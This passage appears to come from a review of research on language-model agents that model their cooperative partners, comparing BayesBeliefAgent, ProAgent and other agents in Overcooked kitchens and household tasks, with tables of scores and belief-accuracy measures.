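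Cross and colleagues tested the agent in a divided kitchen, where one player is closer to the tomatoes and the other to the serving point. Its partners were fixed programs, ranging from skilled cooks to one that did nothing useful. The agent earned more reward than the comparison agents with every partner, and its lead was larger with partners that contributed something. An agent trained by reinforcement learning with copies of itself did moderately well with a skilled partner but very badly with an unhelpful one, because it had learned to rely on a division of labour.

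A comparison with an agent that had the same planning structure but no module for modeling its partner suggests that the module helped. But the module also makes extra calls to the language model, so the cooking results don't isolate the value of prediction. The researchers tested the module's parts separately only in a competitive game based on rock, paper, scissors, where an agent wins by exploiting a predictable opponent. In that game, scoring and refining the descriptions improved results.

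### Knowing what the partner is doing but sticking to an old plan

An agent with an accurate model of its partner may still react too late. Suppose a cook starts washing plates because its partner is chopping mushrooms, but the partner then goes to wash plates too. The cook may notice the change at once but keep washing because it hasn't finished the job.

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* presents BayesBeliefAgent, in which a language model chooses among skills, which are jobs that take several steps, such as chopping an ingredient. A separate program without a language model uses the partner's recent moves to estimate which skill the partner is carrying out. It interprets those moves with the agent's own movement controller, so the method relies on the partner carrying out skills in much the same way as the agent would.

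The agent treats its partner's recent moves as a contradiction if their combined probability is below 0.04 under the skill it had inferred. Three moves with a probability of 0.3 each are enough, since 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. The agent then interrupts its own skill and asks the language model for a new plan, as long as its earlier estimate was stable and at least 65% certain. A short waiting period prevents it from changing plans too often.

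The researchers tested the agent in a burrito version of Overcooked with 12 partners that it had never met. Reinforcement learning had given each partner different preferences among jobs, but the partners didn't learn during the test. The main comparison was with ProAgent, an earlier language-model planner that infers its partner's intentions but doesn't interrupt a skill when the partner changes course. TALENTS is an agent trained by reinforcement learning that identifies its partner's strategy during play. The table gives average team rewards, with BayesBeliefAgent's scores taken from its GPT-4o version:

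| Kitchen and jobs on which partners differed | ProAgent | Hypothetical Minds | BayesBeliefAgent | TALENTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, plating and washing | 732 | 608 | 1,533 | 1,212 |
| Open, chopping and cooking rice | 388 | 369 | 337 | 398 |
| Open, fetching ingredients | 549 | 480 | 1,420 | 1,101 |
| Ring, plating and washing | 313 | 388 | 663 | 1,019 |
| Ring, chopping and cooking rice | 161 | 188 | 231 | 935 |
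| Ring, fetching ingredients | 271 | 275 | 506 | 1,237 |

BayesBeliefAgent more than doubled ProAgent's score in two of the three open-kitchen tests but scored slightly lower in the third. In a Forced Coordination kitchen, no language-model agent had an average score above 45 with any group of partners, so there was little cooperation to improve. TALENTS did better in most of the tests, which suggests that the language models' planning was a bigger weakness than their knowledge of the partner.

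Hypothetical Minds did about as well as ProAgent across the six tests in the table, averaging 385 to ProAgent's 402. The advantage it had in Cross and colleagues' divided kitchen didn't carry over to these tests, although the researchers had to adapt it to a new game.

To find out whether an accurate belief is enough, the researchers measured how often each agent correctly identified its partner's skill. They also recorded how often an agent had the right estimate but still chose or continued a skill that didn't fit with it. People had decided in advance which skills went well together. These are the averages over all three groups of partners:

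| Measure | Agent | Open | Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's skill identified correctly | ProAgent | 78% | 71% | 60% |
| | BayesBeliefAgent | 79% | 71% | 61% |
| Correct belief but unsuitable action | ProAgent | 41% | 38% | 47% |
| | BayesBeliefAgent | 20% | 28% | 42% |
| Both agents doing the same skill | ProAgent | 30% | 30% | 41% |
| | BayesBeliefAgent | 15% | 23% | 37% |

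The two agents' beliefs were almost equally accurate, but BayesBeliefAgent made half as many unsuitable choices in the open kitchen. Accurate beliefs alone therefore didn't prevent coordination failures.

The researchers also tested the two uses of the belief separately. With the first group of partners in the open kitchen, the agent scored 1,080 without any belief about its partner. Adding the belief only to the prompt raised the score to 1,190, while using it only to interrupt old plans raised it to 1,405. Using it both ways gave 1,533. Interruption alone scored higher than the prompt alone in seven of nine settings, but scores varied so much between runs that many of these differences are uncertain.

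An agent can get much of the same benefit by replanning often. With the first group of partners, an agent that replanned at regular intervals earned 1,490, compared with 1,533 for BayesBeliefAgent, the full method. With the second group, it earned 515, compared with 337 for the full method. But regular replanning took 43 new plans per game with the first group, while BayesBeliefAgent needed two. The partner model's clearest advantage was helping the agent recognize when a new plan was worth making.

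### Why prediction helped some agents and not others

Poor accuracy is an obvious explanation for the household results, since the predictions may have fallen below the break-even accuracy. Szlatincsán and colleagues didn't calculate that threshold, but they compared the robot's lenient accuracy with the drop in success that came with prediction:

| Information about the partner | DeepSeek accuracy | DeepSeek drop in success | Llama 70B accuracy | Llama 70B drop in success |
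|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 27.9% | 7.1 | 38.5% | 3.1 |
| Shared object knowledge | 37.1% | 6.6 | 43.6% | 4.8 |
| Partner's state | 43.8% | 5.2 | 52.9% | 3.7 |
| Both | 49.0% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 4.7 |

DeepSeek lost less as its predictions improved, as we would expect if it was acting on them. The larger Llama model's predictions improved too, but its losses didn't shrink, so accuracy can't fully explain how much a model loses.

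What an agent predicts may matter more. BayesBeliefAgent estimates which skill its partner is using now, which is closer to recognizing behavior than to anticipating it. It also waits for the partner to do something unexpected before it changes plans. The household agents, by contrast, had to predict at every decision and could act on a guess immediately. Szlatincsán and colleagues recommend that robots treat predictions about people as hypotheses to confirm by observation, which is close to how BayesBeliefAgent works.

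GPT-4 could predict a pattern in the Battle of the Sexes but didn't act on it, so making it predict before acting helped. The household agents seem to have relied too much on bad predictions, and a prompt that connects predictions more strongly to actions could make that worse.

Predicting a partner is also less useful when the partner is easy to observe. When the household agents knew where everything was, the larger Llama model did only 1.6 points worse with prediction, or 0.6 points worse if it could also see its partner's state. Both drops could be due to chance. The smaller model still did 6.2 and 2.3 points worse in the same two conditions. Even with this better information, prediction didn't clearly help either model.

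Another possible reason is that both household agents were predicting. BayesBeliefAgent's partners had fixed policies, Hypothetical Minds' cooking partners were fixed programs, and GPT-4's alternating partner never reacted to it. In the house, each agent could leave the cup because it expected the other to fetch it. Mu and colleagues found that language-model agents coordinate worse when their depths of reasoning are badly matched, because they reason too little or too much about each other. Their adaptive agent addresses this by estimating its partner's depth from earlier interactions. Szlatincsán and colleagues always gave the prediction prompt to both agents or neither, so their results can't separate the effect of mutual prediction from that of poor accuracy. Giving the prompt to only one agent would help separate the two effects.

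Chen, Liu and Amato's language-model agents, however, did better when each learned to predict the other. They trained together on a joint reward, so each could learn when its summary of its partner was reliable enough to act on. They also used a separate memory network, so training isn't the only difference between them and the household agents. A fairer comparison would test the same pair of models on the same tasks, once with only a prediction prompt and once after training together.
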